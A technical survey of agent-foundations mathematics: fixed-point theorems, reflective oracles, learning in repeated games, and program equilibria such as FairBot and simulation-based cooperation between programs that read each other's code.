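The proof appears to have a gap. It moves to a restricted model of arithmetic and relies on a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that belongs to the model but has no fixed point there. Such functions exist on the square, as the constructions of Orevkov and Baigger show. None exist on the interval, because the proof that every computable function from [0,1] to itself has a computable fixed point also works inside the model, which contains everything computable from its members.

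McCallum also gives a positive result that uses two topologies on the same set of agents. Each agent is a string of bits with one position for each countable ordinal (the countable ordinals extend the whole numbers into the infinite). The first topology applies when an agent acts, and it counts other agents as close if they share a countable initial part of the agent's string. The second applies when others observe the agent, and closeness then depends on only finitely many bits. The agents under the first topology map continuously onto the policies that are continuous under the second.

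To derive Brouwer's theorem from this map, McCallum needs an extra condition, which implies that *E*(*b*, *b*) is also continuous in the second topology. That condition cannot hold. If it did, a fixed finite set of bits would determine *E*(*b*, *b*) to within, say, 0.1 for every *b*, and the overlapping test would again give a continuous policy that no agent has. Lawvere's proof therefore does not apply to this map, even though the map exists.

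In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2026) states the preprint's extra condition, notes that the existence of a continuous map does not imply it, and warns against describing the work as an unconditional application of Lawvere's theorem. Higuchi does not reproduce the proofs. Unless someone repairs the negative theorem, both of Garrabrant's questions remain open for non-Polish spaces. The ubiquitous version is at least as hard to satisfy as the original, so every negative result about the original question also applies to the ubiquitous one.

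### Variants with a positive answer

A space can contain all its own continuous policies if agents are allowed to give no answer. Higuchi describes an example in which each agent is a set of whole numbers, and each number encodes an instruction of the form "output *n* once the input contains these finitely many numbers". For example, the set {14, 98} encodes two instructions: always output 4, and output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2. A policy is continuous here if each number in the output depends on finitely many numbers in the input, and more input never removes any output. Every such policy has a set of instructions that carries it out.

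A comment on Garrabrant's question suggests building a solution from a space of this kind by finding a continuous map from it onto [0,1] that keeps a copy of the interval fixed. No such map exists, because every continuous policy on this space that always produces a probability is constant. The space contains the empty set, which gives no information, and a continuous policy must respond to every larger set the same way it responds to the empty set. For the same reason, an agent that must halt even against a program that never answers gives the same response to every program.

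Bauer and Hanson show that the answer is yes if we change the underlying mathematics. They construct a *topos*, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice fail. In this universe, a list indexed by the whole numbers contains every function from the whole numbers to [0,1]. If we treat the whole numbers as agents, every policy is some agent's policy, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines.

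The construction depends on the difference between an object and its names. To prove that every list of real numbers omits some real number, Cantor chose smaller and smaller intervals, each avoiding the next number on the list. A program can do this with overlapping tests, but the number it computes depends on which names it receives for the numbers on the list. Joseph Miller showed that this dependence is sometimes unavoidable. He found a sequence of numbers in [0,1] such that if program *n* computes the same number in [0,1] from every name of the sequence, that number is the *n*-th term, so it is not missing from the sequence.

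The proof that Miller's sequence exists uses a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem, so the sequence does not give an independent proof of that theorem. In the new universe, every real number is at least 0 or at most 0, as LLPO requires, but LPO fails. No function on the real numbers in this universe has a jump, but Bauer and Hanson could not determine whether all such functions are continuous.

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) answers both of Garrabrant's questions "in spirit" by replacing topology with computability relative to a special oracle.

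### How many bits must an agent carry?

A designer might settle for policies whose steepness is limited by a modulus of continuity fixed in advance. Simmons points out that, for at least some spaces of opponents, infinite sequences of bits can represent every such policy. But *E* may then require a much more accurate description of the acting agent than any of these policies requires of its opponent.

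A finite case shows how much more *E* must read of the acting agent than of the opponent. Suppose agents are strings of bits, and each policy reads the first *n* bits of its opponent and then cooperates or defects. There are 2ⁿ possible readings and two possible actions for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) policies. If *E* reads *m* bits of the acting agent, it can distinguish at most 2ᵐ policies. To include every policy, *m* must therefore be at least 2ⁿ.

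For *n* = 10, an agent needs 1,024 bits. That is also enough, because the agent can contain a table with one bit for each possible reading of the opponent's first 10 bits, and *E* can look up the matching entry. For *n* = 20 the table has about a million bits, and for *n* = 40 about a trillion. If the agent's output is a probability written with 8 bits, the table is eight times as long.

Agents in such a space can read only a small part of each other, which excludes even some simple behaviour-based policies. Suppose an agent's policy is to treat *b* as *b* treats a fixed agent *c*, and the first 10 bits of *c* encode the number 700. The agent would have to look up entry 700 in *b*'s table, but policies in the space read only the first 10 bits of *b*. Making the strings longer does not solve the problem, because a space of *m*-bit agents could include every policy that reads all *m* bits only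 if *m* were at least 2ᵐ, which is never true.

Simmons's comment gives a much larger bound for the same case. He counts the policies correctly but then uses their number, 2^(2ⁿ), where he should use its logarithm, 2ⁿ. For *n* = 10, his bound is about 10³⁰⁸ bits instead of 1,024. He concludes that no one could feasibly build such an *E*, which is true for *n* = 100 but not for *n* = 10.

A space of agents needs long programs to contain every policy, even if those policies read only a few bits. A program of 1,024 bits can read a million bits of its opponent if its rule is simple enough. But there are 2^1,048,576 policies that read 20 bits, and programs of 1,024 bits can carry out at most 2^1,024 of them.

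## How do reflective oracles let agents predict one another?

Two agents that simulate each other may never finish. A halting oracle doesn't help, because in general it cannot predict programs that use it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

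### Threshold questions

A question consists of a program *M*, which may toss coins and call the oracle, and a fraction *p*. It asks whether *M* cooperates with probability greater than *p*. Let *O*(*M*, *p*) be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every *M* and *p*,

*O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 when *M* cooperates with probability greater than *p*, and

*O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 when *M* defects with probability greater than 1 − *p*.

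These are the probabilities *M* has when it uses *O* itself. Separate calls get independent answers, even if they ask the same question.

If *M* always halts, the second condition applies when it cooperates with probability less than *p*. When the probability is exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer yes with any probability. If *M* may run forever, the oracle can have the same freedom over a range of values of *p*. Suppose *M* cooperates with probability 0.3, defects with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer yes for every *p* below 0.3 and no for every *p* above 0.5. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows any answers between these values. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires a single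 cutoff, below which the oracle answers yes and above which it answers no.

Now let *M* ask the oracle whether *M* cooperates with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle says yes with probability *r*, *M* cooperates with probability 1 − *r*. If *r* were below 1/2, *M* would cooperate more than half the time, so *r* would have to be 1. If *r* were above 1/2, *M* would cooperate less than half the time, so *r* would have to be 0. The only consistent value is *r* = 1/2. If *M* asked about 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to say yes with probability 0.3, and *M* would cooperate with probability 0.7.

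An agent can still find the probability that *M* outputs 1. It asks the oracle whether the probability is above or below 1/2, keeps the half of the interval that the answer indicates, asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. The oracle randomises only when the probability equals the midpoint, which belongs to both halves, so the half the agent keeps contains the probability even when the answer is random.

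Even with the oracle, an agent cannot follow the 0.9 instruction against every program that uses the same oracle. Suppose an agent A did. Let B be a program that queries the oracle about whether A cooperates with B with probability greater than 1/2, then cooperates with probability 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.9 if it is no. If A cooperates with B, B cooperates with probability 0.8, so A should have defected. If A defects, B cooperates with probability 0.9, so A should have cooperated.

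### Two best responders

An agent with two actions, heads and tails, can play a best response by calling the oracle once. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a program *E* simulates the game twice, once with the agent showing heads, for a payoff *u*, and once with the agent showing tails, for a payoff *v*. It then outputs "heads" with probability (*u* − *v* + 1)/2. *E*'s overall probability of outputting "heads" is above 1/2 exactly when heads has the higher expected payoff. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. If the two expected payoffs are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is a best response.

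The simulations end because *E* simulates an opponent that also just calls the oracle once. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

In matching pennies, suppose the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. The row player shows heads with probability *p* and the column player with probability *q*. The row player's *E* outputs "heads" with probability *q*, and the column player's with probability 1 − *p*. If *q* were above 1/2, the row player would always show heads, so *p* would be 1. The column player would then always show tails, so *q* would be 0, a contradiction. If *q* were below 1/2, *p* would be 0 and *q* would be 1, also a contradiction. So *q* must be 1/2, and similarly *p* must be 1/2. Neither program tosses a coin to choose its move, so the randomness must come from the oracle.

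Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every finite game in which each player has two actions, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle on the questions they ask. Game theory usually lists the players separately from the rest of the situation, but here an opponent is part of the program that describes the agent's environment.

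Games can also provide oracles. For a finite set of questions about programs that make a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give consistent answers. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle says about it, three players are enough. The first player's probability of saying yes represents the oracle's probability of saying yes. The third player plays a variant of matching pennies against the second, which forces the second to copy the first player's probability. The first player earns 1/2 for saying no. For saying yes, it earns 1 if the second player says no, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the first two players each say yes half the time.

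### Why a reflective oracle exists

The full oracle has to answer infinitely many questions consistently. The proof that this is possible uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. The generalisation is needed because Brouwer's theorem applies to continuous functions, and an oracle's correct answer jumps from no to yes as *M*'s probability passes *p*.

The program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer shows how a jump can rule out a consistent answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, the correct probability of yes is 1 when *r* is below 1/2 and 0 when *r* is above it. On a graph, these two horizontal pieces never meet the diagonal, where the actual and correct probabilities are equal. But at *r* = 1/2 every probability is correct, which adds a vertical segment that joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal.

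Kakutani's theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a set *K* a non-empty subset of *K*. Some point must belong to its own assigned subset if *K* is compact and *convex* (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the assigned subsets are also convex, and the rule has a *closed graph*. A closed graph means that if points *x*ₙ converge to *x*, and points *y*ₙ, each in the subset assigned to *x*ₙ, converge to *y*, then *y* is in the subset assigned to *x*. Ky Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952.

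In the proof, a point of *K* is an infinite list of numbers. For each question it gives the oracle's probability of saying yes, and for each program, at each stage of its computation, a guess at the probability that the program will cooperate. The rule assigns to each list all the lists that correct it by one step:

- The new probability of yes is 1 if the old guess for *M* is above *p*, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals *p*.
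- The new guess for a program that has halted is 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected.
- The new guess for a program that is still running is the old guess for its next stage. If the next step is a coin toss or an oracle call, it is the average of the old guesses for the possible next stages, weighted by their probabilities.

The graph is closed. If a sequence of guesses converges to a number above *p*, all but finitely many of the guesses are above *p*, so their answers are yes, which is also the correct answer in the limit. If the guesses converge to *p* itself, every answer is allowed. If the definition required "no" at equality, guesses slightly above *p* could converge to *p* while the answers remained yes, and the graph would not be closed. The program that does the opposite would then have no consistent answer.

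Kakutani's theorem therefore guarantees that some list of guesses needs no correction. If a program halts with probability 1, following its computation step by step shows that the listed guess equals its true probability of cooperating, so the oracle's answers are correct.

### A list of every policy

In 2017 Sam Eisenstat used reflective oracles to answer Garrabrant's question "in spirit". The agents are programs numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on, and each receives its opponent's number. The list has to contain every policy that a program can compute with the oracle, rather than every continuous policy.

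Some programs never halt against some opponents, so they have no complete policy. Ordinary programs cannot fix this, because a diagonal argument shows that no program can list exactly the policies of programs that always halt. Eisenstat's *totalising lemma* shows that the oracle can turn any program into one that halts with probability 1 and that cooperates and defects at least as often as the original.

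The new program begins with the interval from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether the original program's probability of cooperating is above the midpoint, and tosses a fair coin. On heads it stops, cooperating if the answer was yes and defecting if it was no. On tails it repeats these steps on the upper half of the interval if the answer was yes and the lower half if it was no.

Suppose the original program cooperates with probability 0.3 and otherwise defects. The new program first queries the oracle on whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is no, so the new program defects in the first round with probability 1/2. The answer for 1/4 is yes, so it cooperates in the second round with overall probability 1/4. The answers for 3/8 and 5/16 are no, and the next answer is yes, which adds 1/32 to the probability of cooperating. The sum 1/4 + 1/32 + … converges to 0.3. The new program needs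 two rounds on average. If the original sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers determine how the new program divides the missing probability between cooperating and defecting.

Applying this to every program gives the required list. Programs that already halt with probability 1 keep their policies, because neither of their two probabilities can increase without the other decreasing. A program with access to the oracle can compute this list.

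The lemma and the recursion theorem together also give the stronger, ubiquitous property, and therefore the FairBot that copies its opponent's probability exactly. Eisenstat then uses Lawvere's argument to derive Brouwer's theorem, but the derivation is circular because the proof that the oracle exists needs Kakutani's theorem. Garrabrant's topological questions remain open.

### What the oracle decides

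No program can compute a reflective oracle's probability of answering yes, even to within 1/3. If one could, we could write a program that estimates this probability for the question "does this program cooperate with probability greater than 1/2?", defects if the estimate is above 1/2, and otherwise cooperates. This program never tosses a coin or calls the oracle, so it always does the same thing, and the oracle must give the correct answer with certainty. The estimate is therefore above 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is yes, so the program defects exactly when it cooperates, which is a contradiction.

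The oracle also determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two agents each ask the oracle whether the other cooperates with probability greater than 0.9, cooperate if the answer is yes, and defect otherwise. They may both always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate with probability exactly 0.9. Each outcome is consistent with some reflective oracle, and the agents' code does not determine which one occurs. Likewise, when FairBot meets a copy of itself, any probability of cooperating is consistent with some reflective oracle.

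Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that, for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The oracle therefore explains how agents can predict each other once they have an equilibrium, but not how they come to have the same one. If one of the two agents above used an oracle under which both cooperate, and the other used an oracle under which both defect, the first would cooperate and the second would defect. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that all players share an oracle is hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

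### Approximating the oracle

A program can approximate some reflective oracles if it can revise its answers. Leike and colleagues number all the questions and build the oracle in stages. At stage *k*, the program assigns each of the first *k* questions a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether their results so far contradict the answers. If it finds no contradiction, it moves to stage *k* + 1, where it adds a question and may adjust the earlier answers slightly. If every choice at that stage fails the check, it backtracks.

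For example, the search might first guess that the oracle always answers yes about the program that does the opposite. A few steps of simulation may not refute this guess, but a longer run will, and the search must then backtrack. Each stage has only finitely many options, and the existence theorem guarantees that some sequence of choices can continue forever. The search therefore backtracks to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle. Such an oracle is called *limit-computable*.

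The program can never determine which answers are final, as with the revised answers to the 0.9 instruction. An agent that has to move now can use only its current guesses, and the theorem gives no bound on how wrong they may be. A halting oracle is enough to compute these limits to any accuracy, but no single program can solve the halting problem with whichever reflective oracle it is given.

### Learning an opponent's strategy

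So far, the agents have known each other's programs. Kalai and Lehrer instead studied players in a repeated game who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to their current beliefs. They proved in 1993 that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if the players' beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning roughly that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

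It is difficult to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Leike and colleagues give a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or the opponent's first defection, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if we add Tit for Tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside the set.

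With a reflective oracle, the set can contain every strategy that a program can compute using the oracle. A program can combine all these strategies into a single prediction, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that may not halt. The program can then call the oracle again to find a best response. Wyeth and colleagues point out that accurate payoff estimates would not be enough to choose an action when the payoffs are equal. The oracle breaks such ties, often at random. Deterministic best responses also exist, but Leike and colleagues state that programs typically cannot compute them, even with the oracle.

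This randomness lets the result avoid an impossibility theorem by Nachbar. The theorem requires that for every randomised strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that violates this condition by asking the oracle in round *t* what program *t* would do, then doing the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set has a program with some number *t*, so in round *t* it takes an action that Wyeth and colleagues' strategy never takes.

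Foster and Young proved another impossibility theorem, in which nature adds small random real numbers to the payoffs. The two actions in matching pennies then almost never have exactly equal expected payoffs, so rational players almost never randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable and does not allow arbitrary real payoffs. The reply is sound, but it means their theorem does not cover payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range.

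Players may also not know which game they are playing, and then Bayesian best responders can fail to reach an equilibrium. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could do better, but each believes that changing its behaviour would very probably lead to a payoff of 0 forever, so neither changes.

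*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by adding exploration. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for some time, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues state that there are limit-computable agents of this kind such that, in every computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. Wyeth and colleagues give fuller proofs and extend the oracle to more than two actions. They also prove the result for Bayesian players in known repeated games, which the earlier paper asserted without proof.

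These agents learn only about situations that occur, so they may respond badly in situations that never arise. They also won't necessarily learn to cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may end up always defecting, because that is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

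*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a related oracle, which an agent can ask whether a universal predictor gives a particular next observation a probability greater than *p*. The worlds that the predictor considers can contain agents that use the predictor.

### Miller's sequence and the countable reals

Joseph Miller's sequence, which no program can diagonalise independently of names, comes from a similar use of Kakutani's theorem. Take any sequence *a* of numbers between 0 and 1, and run program *n* on every name of *a*. Let *J*ₙ be the smallest interval that contains all the numbers it computes. (If the program fails to determine a number, use the whole range it leaves open.) Assign to *a* every sequence whose *n*-th term lies in *J*ₙ for all *n*. By Kakutani's theorem, some sequence μ is assigned to itself. If program *n* computes the same number from every name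 of μ, then *J*ₙ contains only that number, so the *n*-th term of μ must equal it.

Cantor's procedure does not compute the same number from every name of μ, so its interval *J*ₙ has positive length, and the *n*-th term can be any number in it. A reflective oracle has the same kind of freedom when a probability equals the threshold.

In the December 2026 version of their paper, Bauer and Hanson build their mathematical universe from this sequence. Roughly, a statement is true there if a single program can produce evidence for it from every name of μ, though the evidence may depend on the name. Their list of all points of the infinite-dimensional cube resembles Eisenstat's list of policies. If program *m* computes a policy, another program can compute the policy's response to agent *n*, and that program's number is the response's position in μ. If program *m* fails to compute a policy, these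 positions in μ still contain numbers.

Given a real number *x*, a program in this universe can always establish either that *x* is at least 0 or that *x* is at most 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program, with number *n*, that computes max(0, min(1, *y* + *x*)), where *y* is the *n*-th term of μ. The *n*-th term must equal this program's output, so *y* is a fixed point. As before, *y* must then be 1 if *x* is positive and 0 if *x* is negative. A test with overlapping outcomes establishes either that *y* is above 1/3, so *x* is at least 0, or that *y* is below 2/3, so *x* is at most 0. If *x* is 0, μ has already fixed the value of *y*, and the test's result may also depend on the name of μ.

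No function in this universe can have a jump discontinuity. If a function were 0 at 0 and greater than 1 at every positive number, an overlapping test on its value at |*x* − *y*| would decide whether *x* and *y* are equal. Cantor's procedure could then make choices that don't depend on how the numbers are named, and it would find a real number missing from the list.

Bauer and Hanson do not discuss games, so this application to matching pennies is an inference. Let *p* be the opponent's probability of showing heads. For every opponent in this universe, *p* is at least 1/2 or at most 1/2, so heads or tails is a best response, and a program can output one that is. But no function of *p* alone can do so, because it would have to jump at 1/2.

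The earlier opponent, which ran the agent and then moved *p* slightly to make the agent's choice wrong, does not defeat this program. If the opponent's *p* were the same for every name of μ, the program would choose correctly. But the opponent's rule makes every choice wrong, so its *p* must depend on the name, and the opponent therefore has no single probability of showing heads in this universe.

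Reflective oracles suggest the same conclusion about best responses. Suppose two opponents each toss a fair coin but run different code. A reflective oracle may answer yes when the agent asks whether the first shows heads more than half the time, and no when it asks about the second. The agent then shows heads to one and tails to the other. Both are best responses, but the agent's policy is not behaviour-based.

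## How do agents that read each other's code manage to cooperate?

Two ordinary programs can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other's code, without a reflective oracle. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by submitting a different program. Several designs achieve cooperation this way, and they differ in whether the decision depends on the other program's text, a proof about that program, or a finite sample of its behaviour.

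### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz's example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. He also extended the idea to every finite game. A player's *threat point* is the lowest expected payoff the others can hold that player to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that independent mixed strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. To achieve this, all players submit the same program text, which lists everyone's agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. If one player's text differs from the rest, the other programs carry out the punishment listed for that player.

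Program equilibria can give the players unequal payoffs. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 0.6, they earn 1.2 and 2.4 on average. Both payoffs are above 1, so some program equilibrium produces them.

Even a harmless rewrite therefore triggers the full punishment. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a designer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but must decide in advance which ones to include.

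### Proving that the other program cooperates

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, an agent that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof must be in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and otherwise defects. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

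When FairBot plays itself, the two copies cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. They do so because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in this game, and none of them got it right at first.

Write □φ for the statement that φ has a proof in the system. Löb's theorem says that if the system proves □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true"), it also proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, much as programs do in the recursion theorem. The system proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, and can then reason as follows:

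- Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has a proof too, because it is equivalent to ψ.
- □ψ also has a proof, because the system can verify the proof of ψ.
- Together these give a proof of φ, so φ is true, by the assumption □φ → φ.

This argument proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. The system has therefore proved ψ, so it can also prove □ψ, and φ follows.

Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ has a proof, FairBot cooperates, so the system can prove □φ → φ from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof, and both copies cooperate. No matching argument exists for defection, because FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists.

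The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". A proof of A makes the second cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies to "A and B". Barasz and colleagues note that the FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems if those systems have enough in common.

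### How much does the text still matter?

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version of FairBot considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. He shows that Löb's argument still works for large *k*, essentially because writing the number *k* in a proof takes only about log *k* characters. If *k* is too small, both copies defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this for a specific formal system and checked the proof by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

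Critch also proves that differently written agents cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. The limit on each agent's proof search must grow with the length of the opponent's code. With a fixed limit, FairBot would defect against an opponent that always cooperates but contains so much random, unused code that any proof about it would be too long, since the proof has to identify the program.

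Even with the allowance, the response cannot depend only on the other program's behaviour. The bounded FairBot always halts, and it cooperates with some programs and defects against others, so by Rice's theorem it responds differently to some programs that behave identically.

Duclaux and colleagues show that FairBot defects against an opponent called CupodBot, even though CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, each program becomes the other. The formal system treats the two actions symmetrically, so every proof becomes another proof of the same length. The swap therefore gives the same match with the players reversed, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This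 settles, for their formal system, a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open in 2022. FairBot does cooperate with a simple program that always cooperates. But CupodBot cooperates only because its proof search fails, and FairBot has no short enough proof of that failure. The copying FairBot that Garrabrant describes would match both opponents' actions.

FairBot also earns less than it could, because it cooperates with programs that would cooperate even if it defected. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof needs a stronger formal system, which assumes that the system used for the first proof is consistent. In the bounded version that Duclaux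 and colleagues study, both proofs use the same system and the same limit. Whether two such PrudentBots cooperate then depends on an open question about how long it takes a formal system to prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction.

### Simulating the other program

Proving anything about an opponent such as a large neural network may be impractical, but an agent can still run it. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed the εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent once and copies the resulting move. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the bot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, which is continuous in *q*, although the bot never estimates *q*.

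When two of these programs meet, their probability of cooperating satisfies

*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*,

so ε*p* = ε and *p* = 1. With ε = 0.01, a chain of simulations has 99 levels on average before one program cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. At ε = 0 the equation holds for every *p*, and the programs never halt.

As with the copying FairBot, a designer facing this program does best by submitting a cooperator. With ε = 0.01, always defecting earns 1.02 and always cooperating earns 2.

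A small ε makes cooperation sensitive to errors, however. Suppose each program misreads a simulated cooperation as a defection with probability δ. Then

*p* = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)δ).

With ε = 0.01, an error rate of 0.1% lowers *p* to about 0.91, and an error rate of 1% lowers it to about 0.5. As ε and δ both approach 0, *p* depends on their ratio, which is the same difficulty as in robust division.

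### What sampling can and cannot sustain

Simulating the other player only once may be too weak a deterrent against small deviations. In an example from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case the amount doubles. Player 2 then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or keeps all $6. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, player 2 earns (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars on average. This is $2.25 at *q* = 1/4, compared with $2 if player 2 is always fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 earns (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is highest at *q* = 0. The probability that player 1 sends the money is still continuous in *q*, but it now falls fast enough as *q* rises to deter greed.

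Extra simulations can keep programs from halting if the simulated programs also run simulations. Suppose each of three players cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both others. The probability *h* that a program halts satisfies *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*², and for ε below one half the relevant solution is ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, the programs halt about 1% of the time.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer use a shared sequence of random numbers to keep programs from simulating each other forever. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and uses this count to limit the depth of its simulations. It runs the other programs on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, so their counts are lower and the simulations eventually end. The programs can then behave as if they were playing a repeated game and had seen the earlier rounds. They can sustain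 any payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each player more than their threat point.

These programs can also punish an opponent for using private random numbers. Ideally they would do so only if the numbers affected the opponent's move, but by Rice's theorem no program can always decide whether they did. So the programs check only whether the opponent reads the numbers. An opponent that reads a private number and then ignores it still counts as having used it, so the response does not depend only on the opponent's behaviour.

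Without shared randomness, sampling cannot sustain every outcome that comparing texts can. For example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and if all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. The other two each simulate pirate 1 and hire a lawyer if the simulation defects. Their samples are independent, so both hire a lawyer with probability at most 9/16. When they don't both hire one, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, an average of 13. Counting 9 for the case where both do, pirate 1's overall average is at least 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, which is more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

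Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only simulate each other's code cannot make all three pirates always cooperate, unless they can punish by running forever. Tennenholtz's programs can, because they detect any change in pirate 1's program text and punish it with certainty. With simulation, the chance of punishment grows only gradually with the chance of defection, and the two punishers may fail to act together.

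The players don't need this coordination if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Independent simulations can then sustain any payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that exceed the threat points.

### Seeing only part of the other program

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that agents can also cooperate when they see only a noisy number measuring how different they are. Suppose both agents cooperate if this number is at most 1, and the number is twice the gap between their thresholds plus uniform noise between 0 and 1. Identical agents always cooperate and earn 2. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9, it cooperates with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.8, so it earns only 1.9 on average. But if the number includes only half the gap, these probabilities are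 0.85 and 0.95, and the agent with the lower threshold earns 2.05 on average. Cooperation therefore requires a measure sensitive enough to small differences.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general limit for agents with partial information about each other. If every player can switch to any action without changing what the other observes, equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. For example, testing an agent on a fixed list of inputs cannot deter it from defecting on an input outside the list, if it can distinguish that input from the listed ones.

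They also calculated the equilibria of a game with eight programs, including FairBot. Each program receives a probability for every program its opponent might be, and cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least some threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 1, full cooperation required complete information. (These figures assume that certain proofs are too long for the programs to find, which is still an open question.)

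### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Large language models can now read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Replacing almost all the names in the code with meaningless strings, a change that would make CliqueBot defect, lowered o4-mini's accuracy only to 84.2%. Models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness.

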